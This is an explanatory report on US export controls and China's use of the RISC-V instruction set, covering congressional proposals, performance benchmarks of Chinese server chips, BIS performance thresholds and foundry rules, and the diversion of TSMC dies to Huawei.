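The exemption probably helps explain why Google and Nvidia can sit on a board with Huawei and Phytium. RISC-V International also has a growing claim to be an ordinary standards body. According to Moore (2026), it has been eligible since September 2025 to submit its specifications for adoption as formal standards to the joint committee of ISO and the IEC, the two main international standards organisations.

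Ansgar Baums, a geopolitical risk consultant, said in April 2025 that a crackdown on open-source technology was "imminent". He said the easiest way to disrupt an open project would be to put its main Chinese contributors on the Entity List, so that American companies could no longer work with them (Export Compliance Daily, *Expect US Export Control 'Crackdown' on Open Source Tech, Consultant Says*, 2025). But Huawei and Phytium were already on the list, and American companies had kept working on RISC-V. For Baums's method to work on RISC-V, BIS would probably have to narrow the exemption it had widened over the previous four years.

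### What Congress asked for

In October 2023 four senior members of Congress called for action on RISC-V, in statements to Reuters carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Representative Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House select committee on China, wanted Commerce to require any American person or company to get a licence before engaging with Chinese entities on RISC-V. Representative Michael McCaul, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said he would pursue legislation if BIS did not act. Senators Marco Rubio and Mark Warner also wanted tighter controls. Commerce replied that it was constantly reviewing the technology and the threat.

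Gallagher and 17 colleagues from both parties put the demand in a letter on 1 November (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2023). They proposed using the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to require US persons to get a licence before engaging with China on RISC-V or any other instruction set. The specification would have stayed public, but the government could have used the licences to see who was working with whom and to stop American companies from passing on their expertise. The lawmakers asked Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo for answers by 1 December.

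The letter did not define "engaging". A broad definition could have covered an American engineer who answered a Chinese colleague's comment on a public draft. Kevin Wolf, an export lawyer who served at the Commerce Department under President Obama, told Reuters that governments regulate open discussion of technology less often than they regulate products. He said such regulation was possible, though, and that the existing rules on chip exports could provide a framework.

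A licence requirement would still have been legally difficult, because the controls on US persons mainly cover weapons and military intelligence. BIS had justified its October 2022 restriction on servicing Chinese chip factories by the risk that advanced chips would contribute to such weapons. That argument is much harder to make about a general-purpose instruction set, which could equally be used in household appliances. The requirement would also have invited a First Amendment challenge, perhaps a stronger one than in the encryption cases of the 1990s, because people would have needed a licence to talk to each other.

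In April 2024 the Commerce Department announced that it was reviewing the national security implications of RISC-V, according to CSIS. The review itself imposed no restrictions. The department does not appear to have published any findings, and it had issued no resulting rule by the time the Biden administration left office in January 2025.

Warner tried a narrower approach that September. He accepted that BIS should keep treating most open-source technology as outside the export regulations, but he objected to membership organisations run by companies. According to the press release *Warner Pushes Trump Administration to Address U.S. Companies Enabling PRC Technology Advances* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2025), some of these organisations more closely resembled "economic cartels". Besides RISC-V International, he named the PyTorch Foundation, which oversees a widely used set of AI programming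 tools, and two other groups that work on computing standards. He asked BIS to consider using its deemed-export authority when American firms contribute to projects in which companies on the Entity List hold governance roles. He also asked BIS to identify such organisations and write guidance for American firms on whether to join them and use their technology.

Deemed-export authority is poorly suited to restricting American work on RISC-V. It covers only releases inside the United States, so a Huawei engineer who joins a video call from Shenzhen is receiving an ordinary export. If an American contributor posts work publicly, the exclusion for published information applies. If the contributor shares an unpublished draft to develop a standard, the standards exemption probably applies. The remaining cases are mainly private exchanges of technology with a listed company, for which the Entity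 List already requires a licence.

The guidance might have had more effect than the deemed-export rule, because in 2019 legal uncertainty alone made companies withdraw from standards work. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not appear to have issued any such guidance. The summary of its November 2026 rule on advanced chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), does not mention instruction sets.

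### Do American engineers help China escape the controls?

The lawmakers were concerned that RISC-V needs no licence, whereas the British or American government may be able to stop Arm from licensing its instruction set to a Chinese company. In their November 2023 letter, they argued that American engineers were making the problem worse, because they did much of the work on the standard and Chinese members gained expertise by taking part. The lawmakers cited a report that China accounted for half of all RISC-V chips shipped in 2022. They also quoted Ni Guangnan, of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who had linked RISC-V to China's wish for "technological self-reliance". According to CSIS, Serge Leef, a programme manager at DARPA, thought it quite possible that open instruction sets were saving China 20 years of engineering.

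Warner added that American companies were partly responsible. He said they had supported open standards to avoid paying licence fees to other American and allied firms, and had thereby helped create an alternative for China.

Calista Redmond, then chief executive of RISC-V International, compared RISC-V to Ethernet, the standard for wired computer networks. *Restrictions could slow global chip innovation, RISC-V* (Love, 2023) reports that she said the published standards were not a full blueprint for a chip, and that North America, Europe and Asia had contributed to them equally. Nigel Cory, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued in July 2024 that participants in standards meetings usually discussed what a product must do so that everyone's software would run on it, and that some officials mistakenly imagined companies disclosing confidential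 technology there. CSIS agrees that companies do not have to reveal their chip designs to help write the standard.

These replies are right about the documents. The SPMP specification, for example, defines what each memory entry contains and when the processor must refuse access, but it does not explain how to build a fast circuit that does this.

They are less convincing about what people learn while writing the documents. The 30 contributors to SPMP include Krste Asanović and Andrew Waterman, two of the original designers of RISC-V, and Greg Favor, who now chairs the TSC for Qualcomm. A university team that spends seven years answering comments from such people probably learns things about processor design that never appear in the specification. The lawmakers wanted to license this transfer of expertise, which nobody seems to have measured. American companies also benefit, since they can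 now use SPMP for free.

CSET also questioned whether RISC-V undermined the existing controls. Those controls cover advanced AI chips, whose designers typically use their own in-house instruction sets. RISC-V is mainly for general-purpose processors, which were well below the performance limits when CSET wrote in January 2024. But CSET saw a future problem, because BIS does not intend to raise the limits and the processors in ordinary phones and computers will probably exceed them eventually. An open instruction set could then help China design chips it was not allowed to buy.

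Critics mainly argued that a restriction would hurt Americans more than it hurt China. CSET thought that work on the standard would probably continue without them, that start-ups might move abroad, and that larger companies might go back to less suitable proprietary instruction sets. CSIS argued that some American firms would still need RISC-V but would lose their influence over it. Cory expected American firms to end up with a US-only version of RISC-V while everyone else used the global one. They would have to pay to develop chips for both.

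Andrew "bunnie" Huang, an American engineer who designs and sells electronics, described how the proposed restrictions would affect a small business in an open letter to President Biden, *Regarding Proposed US Restrictions on RISC-V*, posted on bunniestudios. His products already used a RISC-V core developed in Europe, so a barrier to American participation would not have made the technology any more American. He feared that teachers would drop RISC-V from their courses to avoid accidentally teaching someone from an embargoed organisation. Companies that gave up RISC-V would probably have to pay Arm, which is not American either. Huang wanted the government to invest in American RISC-V companies instead.

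Huang and RISC-V International had an obvious interest in opposing restrictions. CSET and CSIS had less at stake but reached much the same conclusion.

The critics may have underestimated how much the standard depends on American engineers. If no Chinese team led an extension until 2026, losing the Americans would probably delay new features for some years. But the delay would affect everyone, and Chinese companies would keep the base instruction set and every extension already ratified. They could also add their own features without waiting for RISC-V International. China has had a national RISC-V working committee since 2023, whose leading participants include Huawei's chip subsidiary HiSilicon and the National University of Defense Technology, both on the Entity List. If American restrictions split the standard, that committee could take over the Chinese version.

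## What Chinese firms have built on RISC-V

Chinese companies have shipped billions of cheap chips with RISC-V cores, and in 2026 several of them announced RISC-V server processors. Most of these processors are too new for outsiders to have tested, and the Chinese RISC-V cores that outsiders have tested are several times slower than current Arm and x86 cores.

### Billions of small chips

Alibaba licenses a family of RISC-V core designs called Xuantie, which includes the C910. In October 2026 its chief chip scientist, Meng Jianyi, told a RISC-V conference in Shenzhen that shipments of Xuantie chips had passed six billion, according to 凤凰网's *阿里达摩院：玄铁芯片出货超60亿颗，首发车规增强芯片E908A* (2026). Most of them are probably controllers, the small processors inside appliances, sensors and network equipment.

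Unit counts are a poor measure of computing power. Nvidia estimated that it shipped over a billion RISC-V cores in 2024, as Brown notes, but those cores manage its graphics chips and do none of the heavy arithmetic.

Estimates of RISC-V's market share vary widely. Ni Guangnan, the engineer whom members of Congress quoted in 2023, said that RISC-V already had 25% of the world processor market (冀, 2026, *聚力开源“芯”生态 国产算力谋破局*). But the research firm Omdia forecasts that it will reach about 25% only in 2030, according to 凤凰网. Andrea Gallo, who runs RISC-V International, told the Shenzhen conference that the share was 2.5% in 2021 and would reach 33.7% in 2031 (东方财富网, 2026, *第六届RISC-V中国峰会*). At a constant growth rate, that would put the share at about 9% in 2026, so Ni's figure is probably too high or measures something different.

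Chinese sales of RISC-V chips are growing fast from a low base. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan put sales of RISC-V main control chips in China at 37.7 billion yuan (about $5.5 billion) in 2025, up from 1.1 billion in 2021, according to *RISC-V summit in Shenzhen highlights China's booming chip design industry* (Zhang, 2026). Firmer figures come from the accounts of Eswin, which recently became the first Chinese RISC-V specialist to list its shares in Hong Kong. They show revenue of 320 million yuan from computing chips and related products in 2025, up from 375,000 yuan in 2023.

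### XiangShan, an open core for servers

The Institute of Computing Technology, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, started the XiangShan project in 2019 to design a fast RISC-V core and publish it. Anyone can download the complete circuit description and the software tools the engineers use to check it. One of those tools simulates the design alongside a simple model of the RISC-V specification and flags any difference in their results.

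*XiangShan* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes two lines of cores. Nanhu is a smaller core for industrial equipment, and its designers compared it to Arm's Cortex-A76, a phone core from 2018. Kunminghu is for servers, and they compared it to Arm's Neoverse N2. The second version of Nanhu took almost two years from the start of the project to a working test chip, which came back from the factory in April 2023.

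Publishing the core has let competing companies share the cost of designing it. China Mobile, China Telecom, ZTE, Alibaba and Tencent all help develop Kunminghu, according to 冀. By 2024 companies were using XiangShan in at least six chip projects, including a 5-nanometre AI accelerator that Wang and colleagues listed as delivered.

The Academy presented a new version in March 2026, along with what it called the first open-source design for the network that connects a chip's cores (World Internet Conference (2026)). In October the Beijing Institute of Open Source Chip, which develops XiangShan with the Academy, released Kunminghu V3 and said it had begun work on V5.

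### Fifteen points per gigahertz

Chinese engineers compare these cores by their scores on SPEC CPU2006, a set of ordinary programs that includes a compiler and a chess engine. For each program, the tester divides the running time on a reference machine, a 1997 Sun workstation, by the running time on the new processor. The score is the geometric mean of these ratios. Dividing the score by the clock speed in gigahertz measures how much work the core does per clock cycle. For example, a core that scores 45 at 3 gigahertz gets 15 points per gigahertz.

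*英伟达CPU压境，中国RISC-V迎战* (虎嗅网, 2026), a column that relies heavily on unnamed experts, says the industry treats 15 points as the entry mark for high-performance computing because fast x86 and Arm cores start at roughly that level. It puts the leading Chinese open core at 14.78 and says at least five commercial designs have passed 15, with some reaching 16 to 18.

XiangShan's published scores have risen quickly. Nanhu V2 scored about 10 points per gigahertz on a real chip. In 2024 Wang and colleagues reported 44 points at 3 gigahertz for Kunminghu, or 14.7 per gigahertz, and almost 16.7 per gigahertz after tuning the compiler. The version that the Academy presented in March 2026 scored 16.5, according to Design & Reuse's *China’s tech self-sufficiency drive reaches new milestone with powerful RISC-V chips* (2026). Kunminghu V3 is supposed to reach 22, and the target for V5 is 26.

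These numbers are uncertain, partly because the 2024 figures for Kunminghu came from simulation rather than a chip. Simulating a whole program would take far too long, so the team used a tool called SimPoint to pick short representative stretches and estimated the rest from them. *SPEC CPU2026 Under the Microscope* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked SimPoint against real hardware on a newer set of programs. SimPoint's estimates were within 2% for 64 of 90 inputs but 43% off for one. Errors that large should partly cancel out over a whole suite.

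The suite is also old. SPEC, the industry body that publishes it, has replaced it twice, most recently in May 2026. Designers have had twenty years to tune cores and compilers for its programs, and compiler tuning alone raised Kunminghu's score by 14%. SPEC stopped accepting CPU2006 results in 2018, so few current Arm and x86 chips have official scores to compare with the Chinese ones.

A score per gigahertz also doesn't account for clock speed. The 2024 simulation assumed 3 gigahertz, but the first commercial chip with Kunminghu cores runs them at no more than 2.1 gigahertz and is made on an older manufacturing process.

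### The C950 and the V100

Alibaba launched its fastest core, the Xuantie C950, in March 2026. *阿里玄铁C950成全球首款原生运行27B大模型的RISC-V服务器CPU* (钟, 2026) describes a processor with 64 of these cores, running at up to 3.2 gigahertz. Alibaba says a single core scores over 70 on the integer programs of CPU2006, or about 22 points per gigahertz. In August the company said the processor could run a 27-billion-parameter version of its Qwen language model at 30 tokens (short pieces of text) per second without a graphics chip. 钟 says TSMC makes the processor on a 5-nanometre process, but DonanımHaber's *Alibaba, Nvidia'yı izliyor* treats this as an allegation.

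SpacemiT, a start-up in Hangzhou, unveiled the V100 server chip with the XiangShan team at the Shenzhen conference in October. It has 46 cores, according to ServerNews' *46 ядер RISC-V и 8 каналов DDR5* (2026). Six are Kunminghu cores and the other 40 are SpacemiT's own X100, a smaller core that runs at up to 2.4 gigahertz. The chip uses a 12-nanometre process and draws about 120 watts.

SpacemiT says it developed the V100's key designs itself over about three years. But heise's *RISC-V CPU for servers with 12-nanometer technology from China*, which covered the chip when SpacemiT first announced it, reports that the X100 derives from OpenC910, Alibaba's published version of the C910. Both kinds of core in the V100 therefore descend from designs that other Chinese organisations gave away, which provided more than the RISC-V specification does.

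SpacemiT promised 9 points per gigahertz for the X100, well below the entry mark. Based on the claimed scores, each of the six Kunminghu cores should be about 1.6 times as fast as an X100.

| Product | Maker's score per gigahertz | Stage by late 2026 | Independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Xuantie chips | Not applicable | Over six billion shipped | Many, over several years |
| Sophgo SG2044 (64 Xuantie cores) | Not given | On sale | Several |
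| SpacemiT K3 (eight X100 cores, eight AI cores) | 9 for the X100 | Released in April 2026 | Several |
| SpacemiT V100 | 9 for the X100 | Unveiled in October 2026 | None known |
| Xuantie C950 | About 22 | Demonstrated | None known |
| Kunminghu V3 | 22 | Design released in October 2026 | None known |

It is hard to tell how many of the new server chips customers can buy. 东方财富网 lists the C950, the V100 and four rivals as somewhere between a first showing and mass production, without specifying the stage of each. Meng made the more modest claim that in 2026 there were many servers the industry could demonstrate.

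### What independent tests found

The X100 is available in SpacemiT's smaller K3 chip, so its test results give some idea of what most of the V100's cores can do. Lin and colleagues ran the integer programs of SPEC CPU2026 on a K3, an Intel Xeon 8480+ and Amazon's Arm-based Graviton4. The X100 completed an average of 1.00 instructions per clock cycle, compared with 2.40 for the Xeon and 3.32 for the Graviton4. The Xeon and Graviton4 also have faster clocks, and RISC-V needed slightly more instructions. Together, these differences would make one X100 core about 4.6 times slower than a core in either chip, or about four times slower at the V100's higher clock speed.

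Other tests found a similar or larger gap. *Performance Evaluation of Fast Fourier Transforms on Emerging RISC-V Hardware* (2026) found that the X100 and the SG2044's cores ran Fourier transforms, a common operation in scientific computing, at about 15% of the speed of an AMD Zen 5 core.

In *Toward Open ISA Supercomputing*, Venieri, Madella and colleagues (2026) compared whole machines and found Sophgo's SG2044 8 to 15 times slower than Intel and Nvidia servers on several workloads. The SG2044 machine had 64 cores, against 112 in the Intel machine and 144 in the Nvidia one, which explains part of the gap. Each SG2044 core can also do less vector arithmetic per clock cycle, and the chip is made with an older manufacturing process.

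The SG2044 did much better at running a language model. It generated 17.4 tokens per second with OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 14.0 on the Intel machine, and used less energy per token than either rival. Generating text for one user depends more on how fast a processor can read the model's weights from memory than on how fast it can calculate, and the SG2044 has fast memory. The test used common open-source software, which may not get the best out of Intel's chip. Alibaba's demonstration of Qwen on the C950 used a similarly favourable task.

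There is also evidence that the basic designs are sound. *Great Expectations* (Nassyr, Chawla et al., 2026) found that the X100 reached about 76% of its theoretical maximum when multiplying large matrices. That efficiency is competitive with that of Nvidia's Arm-based Grace processor, though the X100 is far slower.

### Incompatible chips and missing software

Any company may add its own instructions to RISC-V. This is useful for a washing-machine controller, which runs one program for its whole life, but causes trouble in a server, because a program that relies on one company's custom instructions will fail on another company's chip. Published core designs can have similar compatibility problems. The open C910 core, for example, uses its own non-standard connections for interrupts, debugging and memory traffic, so engineers have to adapt other components to fit it.

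RISC-V International has responded with two standards. The RVA23 profile lists the features that every compliant 64-bit application processor must have, including vector instructions and support for virtual machines. It covers only the processor core. The server platform specification, which reached version 1.0 in June 2026, covers the rest of the machine: how it starts up, connects to other devices, handles hardware faults, and lets administrators manage it remotely. One copy of Linux should run unmodified on any server that meets both standards, as 钛媒体's *一步一个脚印，RISC-V落地生根* explains. SpacemiT says the V100 is the first chip to meet the full server specification.

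The standards already save work. Ubuntu 26.04, a popular version of Linux, installs on a server processor from the American company SiFive without any porting. But Meng complained that the profiles still contain many optional extensions and that each industry wants its own selection. Krste Asanović, one of RISC-V's original designers, told the conference that some manufacturers implement a required feature in a way that runs so slowly it barely meets the minimum. Software may then run correctly on every compliant chip but well on only a few.

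Much software still needs that tuning. Lin and colleagues failed to compile one of their 26 test programs on the K3. Nassyr and colleagues had to write some of their tests in assembly language because current compilers could not make good use of RISC-V's vector instructions. Chen Zhibiao, whose company makes the Chinese database Yashan, said the database now works on RISC-V but performs much worse there in the situations that matter most. Asanović expected RISC-V to take a long time to replace other architectures in data centres. An executive at LX Computing (蓝芯算力), which has its own RISC-V server chip, thought the software would be reasonably good by 2035.

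Factory capacity is a further constraint, and 冀 describes it as the most urgent one.

### The routes through Arm, x86 and MIPS

Dai Weimin, the founder of the chip-design company VeriSilicon, says Chinese designers choosing an instruction set can have only two of three things: plentiful software, a supply they control, and independence from foreign owners. According to 虎嗅网, x86 has the software, but foreign companies control it. Arm sells licences to use and modify its technology but still defines the architecture. A private Chinese instruction set offers control and independence but attracts little software. Dai thinks only RISC-V could eventually provide all three.

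Arm still licenses most of its designs in China. But in December 2022 the Financial Times reported that Arm would not sell Alibaba its fastest server cores, the Neoverse V series, because it expected Britain and the United States to refuse export licences. The Graviton4 and Grace processors in the tests above both use Neoverse V2. Chinese customers may still be able to buy finished chips that are faster than the designs they can license. Nvidia planned to take Chinese orders for Vera, its newer Arm-based server processor, from August 2026, at more than $20,000 each.

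Older licences have remained useful to Chinese chipmakers. AMD licensed its first-generation Zen design to joint ventures with the Chinese company Hygon in 2016. BIS put Hygon on the Entity List in June 2019, and AMD gave it no newer designs, but Hygon kept developing the one it had. By June 2026 it was presenting x86 processors with up to 128 cores (Mujtaba, 2026, *Hygon's 128-Core & 512-Thread C86 CPU Targets Intel Xeon*). Another Chinese company, Zhaoxin, has access to x86 through its Taiwanese partner VIA. Huawei and Phytium build server processors under licences for an earlier version of Arm's instruction set.

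Loongson built processors under a MIPS licence for about a decade, then introduced its own proprietary instruction set, LoongArch, in 2021. MIPS was in decline by then, and the American company that owned it switched to RISC-V the same year. Loongson no longer depends on any foreign licence, but it has to persuade programmers to support an instruction set that hardly anyone outside China uses.

### Did the controls cause the turn to RISC-V?

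If American controls caused China's turn to RISC-V, the important Chinese projects should have started after the controls, and mainly in the areas the controls affected.

| Date | Controls | RISC-V in China |
|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | | RISC-V's developers hold a workshop in Shanghai |
| April to July 2018 | Commerce bars ZTE from buying American parts, then relents | Shanghai invites RISC-V projects to apply for subsidies |
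| May to July 2019 | BIS lists Huawei and then Hygon | Alibaba announces the C910 |
| 2019 | | The Academy of Sciences starts XiangShan |
| October to December 2022 | BIS restricts advanced chips and chipmaking equipment; Arm withholds Neoverse V | |
| 2023 | BIS lists Loongson | SpacemiT starts the V100 at about this time; the national working committee forms |
| January 2025 | BIS lists Sophgo | |
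| 2026 | | The industry ministry includes RISC-V in its five-year plan for electronics |

The dates do not support the simplest version of the claim that US restrictions drove Chinese firms to RISC-V. Chinese interest in RISC-V was already visible in 2017. Alibaba announced the C910 two months after BIS added Huawei to the Entity List, but a core that complex usually takes years to design, so the work almost certainly began before the listing. Sophgo was also selling RISC-V server chips before it was listed itself.

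The ZTE ban makes the early history less clear. It nearly destroyed the company within weeks and alarmed the whole Chinese industry, and Shanghai offered subsidies only three months later. The ban may have prompted the offer, but officials could already have been planning it. XiangShan's history gives only the year the project began, so it could have started before or after the Huawei listing.

Most of the six billion Xuantie chips are probably in products where export controls have never mattered, because Chinese companies could always license a small Arm core. They had a commercial reason to choose RISC-V, which was to avoid Arm's license fee. Companies and governments that face no American controls have also chosen RISC-V. The European Union, for example, is supporting a project worth about €240 million to develop RISC-V processors for supercomputers.

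The firms that the controls hit hardest did not rush to adopt RISC-V either. Hygon stayed with x86, Phytium and Huawei kept Arm for their main processors, and Loongson designed its own instruction set. A company with a working design and loyal customers has little reason to start again. Sun Yanbang, a co-founder of SpacemiT, said in October that switching to RISC-V may not be worth the money when the existing system already works well.

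The export controls probably mattered much more for servers. Arm's best server cores became unavailable to Chinese companies in late 2022, and SpacemiT began its three years of work on the V100 about a year later. 虎嗅网 lists tighter export controls as one of four reasons for the push into high-performance RISC-V, along with demand for AI computing, lower costs and government support. The government support may be partly a response to the controls, since much of it came after 2022. Without the controls, Chinese companies would probably still have used RISC-V in billions of controllers, but fewer would have had a reason to spend years designing a server core when they could have licensed a faster one from Arm.

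## Controls on chip manufacturing, design tools and computing power

A company that builds a server processor on RISC-V does not need Arm's permission, but it needs the same kind of factory and the same design software as a company that builds on Arm. The United States controls access to both. It also controls the fastest AI chips and, since November 2026, the supply of chips to foreign data centres that rent large numbers of them to Chinese companies. All of these controls apply regardless of a chip's instruction set.

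### The performance test for AI chips

BIS identifies AI chips mainly by their total processing performance (TPP). The definition in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) starts from the multiply-accumulate, the step that neural networks repeat most: multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. If a chip can do M trillion of these a second on numbers b bits long, then

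TPP = 2 × M × b

summed over all the processing units on the chip. The 2 reflects the industry's habit of counting a multiply-accumulate as two operations, so TPP is simply trillions of operations per second times bit length. A chip that works at several bit lengths gets the highest of its scores. Shortcuts that skip over zeros do not count.

Nvidia's A100, from 2020, performs 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992, above the main threshold of 4,800. When BIS introduced the test in 2022, it controlled only chips that also had fast connections to other chips, and Nvidia soon offered China the A800, an A100 with slower connections. In 2023, BIS dropped that condition and added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this measure, a buyer could combine several small, fast chips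 that each scored below 4,800. The A100 covers 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.

Neither calculation depends on the instruction set. An accelerator made of RISC-V cores would also score 4,992 if it matched the A100's speed. A general-purpose processor scores far lower whatever its instruction set. One with 64 cores running at 2.6 gigahertz, each doing 16 multiply-accumulates per clock cycle on 16-bit numbers, performs about 5.3 trillion operations a second and scores 85.

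The main thresholds in early December 2026 were as follows. The November rule added the data-centre threshold and does not appear to have changed the others.

| Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more, or 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92 | The chip needs a licence for China and certain other countries |
| TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 with a density of 1.6 to 5.92, or 1,600 or more with a density of 3.2 to 5.92 | The same, for slower data-centre chips |
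| TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second | BIS reviews exports from the United States to China case by case instead of presuming denial |
| Combined TPP above 12,000,000 | A data centre that provides this much to companies headquartered in China needs a licence for its chips |

A chip that scores below 4,800 is subject to the test only if its maker designed or markets it for data centres. The 21,000 limit comes from BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which made it possible to export Nvidia's H200 (which scores about 15,800) to China. The exporter must have an American laboratory test the chips and may send China no more than half as many as it has sold for use in the United States.

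### Sophgo and the chip inside Huawei's processor

Anyone with a finished chip's datasheet can calculate its total processing performance (TPP), but a factory receives only a file of patterns to print. Until 2025, the factory largely relied on the customer to say what the chip could do.

Sophgo, which designed the SG2042 and SG2044 server processors, is affiliated with Bitmain, a Chinese maker of cryptocurrency-mining machines. In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, one of Huawei's AI processors, and found a die (a piece of silicon carrying a circuit) made by TSMC. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 to comply with American rules. TSMC found that the die matched one it had made for Sophgo, and stopped shipments to Sophgo. Sophgo said it had never done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly.

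The next month Commerce sent TSMC an "is informed" letter, a notice in which BIS tells one company that a particular export now needs a licence. According to Reuters, the letter stopped TSMC from shipping Chinese customers AI chips made on 7-nanometre or more advanced processes. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

Gregory Allen of CSIS reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend dies for companies acting for Huawei, and Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, estimated nearly three million. Huawei's next processor, the 910C, uses two dies, so even two million would have been enough for about a million processors if every die worked. In this period the control did not deny Huawei access to TSMC's manufacturing, though Huawei presumably paid more to buy through other companies and could not be sure of its supply.

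RISC-V was incidental to this. The dies were for an AI processor with Huawei's own architecture, and Sophgo's RISC-V chips were separate products. But an Entity List entry covers a company's whole business, so it affected those chips too. Sophgo had announced a desktop processor, the SG2380, with RISC-V cores licensed from the American company SiFive, but it does not appear to have reached the market. The SG2044 did, though Sophgo has not explained where it can have more made. RISC-V gave Sophgo a free specification and a choice of cores, but Sophgo still needed a manufacturer to replace TSMC.

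### What a factory must now presume

BIS issued its due-diligence rule for foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, in the same week that it listed Sophgo. Until then, foundries were supposed to be suspicious of an order for a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors use. BIS acknowledged that a chip with fewer transistors could exceed the performance threshold, and that a customer could order dies just under the limit and have another firm package them into something faster. The foundry might not be able to check, because some contracts forbid it to analyse the design.

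The rule therefore changes what the foundry has to assume. It covers any logic chip made at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below, or with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface instead of lying flat in it. A foundry or packaging company that exports such a chip must presume that it is an AI chip for data centres with a performance above the threshold. There are three ways to overcome the presumption:

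- A designer that BIS has approved states the chip's TPP and density. The initial list had 33 designers, among them Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek, but no RISC-V specialist. Other designers based in Taiwan and most countries allied with the United States counted as "authorized" until 13 April 2026 if the foundry reported their orders to BIS. Since then, a designer has had to apply for approval, and keeps authorized status for only 180 days after applying.
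- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other embargoed countries, and attests that the package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- One of 24 approved packaging companies packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

Transistor count is used as a proxy for performance because a foundry can check it. The foundry multiplies the area of each die by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre, then adds up the dies in the package. A 400-square-millimetre die counts as 12 billion transistors at 30 million per square millimetre, roughly the density of a 12-nanometre process. At 140 million, closer to a 5-nanometre process, a die reaches the limit of 30 billion at about 214 square millimetres. The limit for packages without high-bandwidth memory rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

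These attestations meant that Chinese designers could still legally use TSMC. A company that was not on the Entity List could have a 12-nanometre RISC-V processor made in Taiwan without a licence if TSMC packaged it and attested that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors.

The November 2026 rule closed that route. Neither kind of attestation is now available to designers that are in China, Russia or another country of concern, or whose ultimate parent is, or to designers in Singapore and four other countries that the rule singles out for diversion risk (이, 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*). The aim was to stop Chinese-owned front companies in South-East Asia from dividing an AI chip into dies below the transistor limit and ordering them from Korean or Taiwanese foundries. Designers barred from attesting now need approved or authorized status, which the 2025 rule denies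 to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent.

The rules may affect RISC-V much more than the performance thresholds suggest. Together, they seem to require a licence whenever a foreign foundry using American equipment sends a Chinese designer a processor made on one of these processes, even if the processor scores 85. BIS still presumes denial for chips shipped from abroad, because its more lenient policy covers only exports from the United States. This would affect Alibaba's C950, if TSMC makes it, and SpacemiT's 12-nanometre V100, if it comes from a foundry outside China.

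The rule will also hurt companies that have nothing to do with smuggling. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean, including Samsung, and small designers without American approval were the main users of the attestations, according to 이. An honest start-up in Singapore, for example, can no longer use them.

### Design software, withdrawn and restored

BIS at first controlled only the most advanced chip-design software. In August 2022 it announced a licence requirement for tools specially designed for gate-all-around transistors, which foundries use in their newest processes. Its control list, as amended in January 2025, also covers tools for combining several dies in one package and for multipatterning, in which a factory prints a single layer of a chip in several passes. Chinese factories depend on multipatterning because they cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines.

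In late May 2025 BIS suddenly extended its controls to ordinary chip-design software. It sent "is informed" letters to the three dominant suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, requiring licences to supply the software to customers in China. Synopsys stopped sales and services there and withdrew its financial forecasts. BIS cancelled this requirement on 2 July, after the US and China agreed to relax restrictions on both sides. China had been restricting exports of rare earths, the metals used in many magnets and motors.

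The ban lasted about six weeks, too short to show how well it would have worked. Designing an advanced processor takes years, and engineers could keep using the design software they had already installed for a while. A permanent ban would probably do more damage, because customers rent these tools for fixed periods and need new versions for each new manufacturing process. The Basilisk project showed that open-source tools can already produce a working RISC-V chip, but on an older 130-nanometre process.

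The reversal also weakened the threat. Chinese designers had learned that Washington could cut off their tools within days, which gave them a reason to buy inferior Chinese ones. They then got the American tools back before they had to rely on the substitutes. Beijing learned that Washington would lift the control in exchange for minerals.

### Russian designs without a factory

Russia's processor companies show what can happen when such controls are effective. Baikal Electronics designed chips with Arm cores, including the Baikal-S, a 48-core server processor. MCST designed its Elbrus processors around its own instruction set, which no foreign company could withdraw. TSMC made both companies' best chips, using processes as advanced as 16 nanometres.

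After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States extended its foreign direct product rules to Russia, Taiwan joined the sanctions, and TSMC stopped supplying both companies. In May Britain imposed sanctions on both companies, which barred Arm from giving Baikal new licences.

MCST owned its instruction set and core designs, so it was more independent than any Chinese company using RISC-V, but it still could not get its modern processors made. The most advanced volume process in Russia, at Mikron near Moscow, was 90 nanometres. Moving a 16-nanometre design there means redesigning it as a much smaller and slower chip. Baikal tried to have its processors packaged in Russia, but the newspaper Vedomosti reported in 2024 that about half of those packaged there were defective. Baikal has since announced a microcontroller with RISC-V cores, a kind of chip that old factories can make.

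The controls denied Russia a modern processor industry, at least for several years, but Russian companies kept buying Intel and AMD chips at higher prices through intermediaries in places such as Hong Kong and Turkey.

China is much harder to cut off because it has its own chip factories. Its largest chip manufacturer, SMIC, was making 7-nanometre phone chips for Huawei by 2023. American, Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking equipment limit how many such chips SMIC can make and raise the cost of each.

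### The shortage at the Shenzhen summit

Chinese RISC-V companies were already short of manufacturing capacity before the November rule. When they held their summit in Shenzhen in October 2026, some had orders for 60,000 *pian* but had delivered only 20,000 to 30,000, according to 冀. *Pian* can mean wafers (the silicon discs on which factories print chips) or individual chips, and the article does not specify which. It attributes the shortage to foundries favouring their biggest customers and does not mention export controls.

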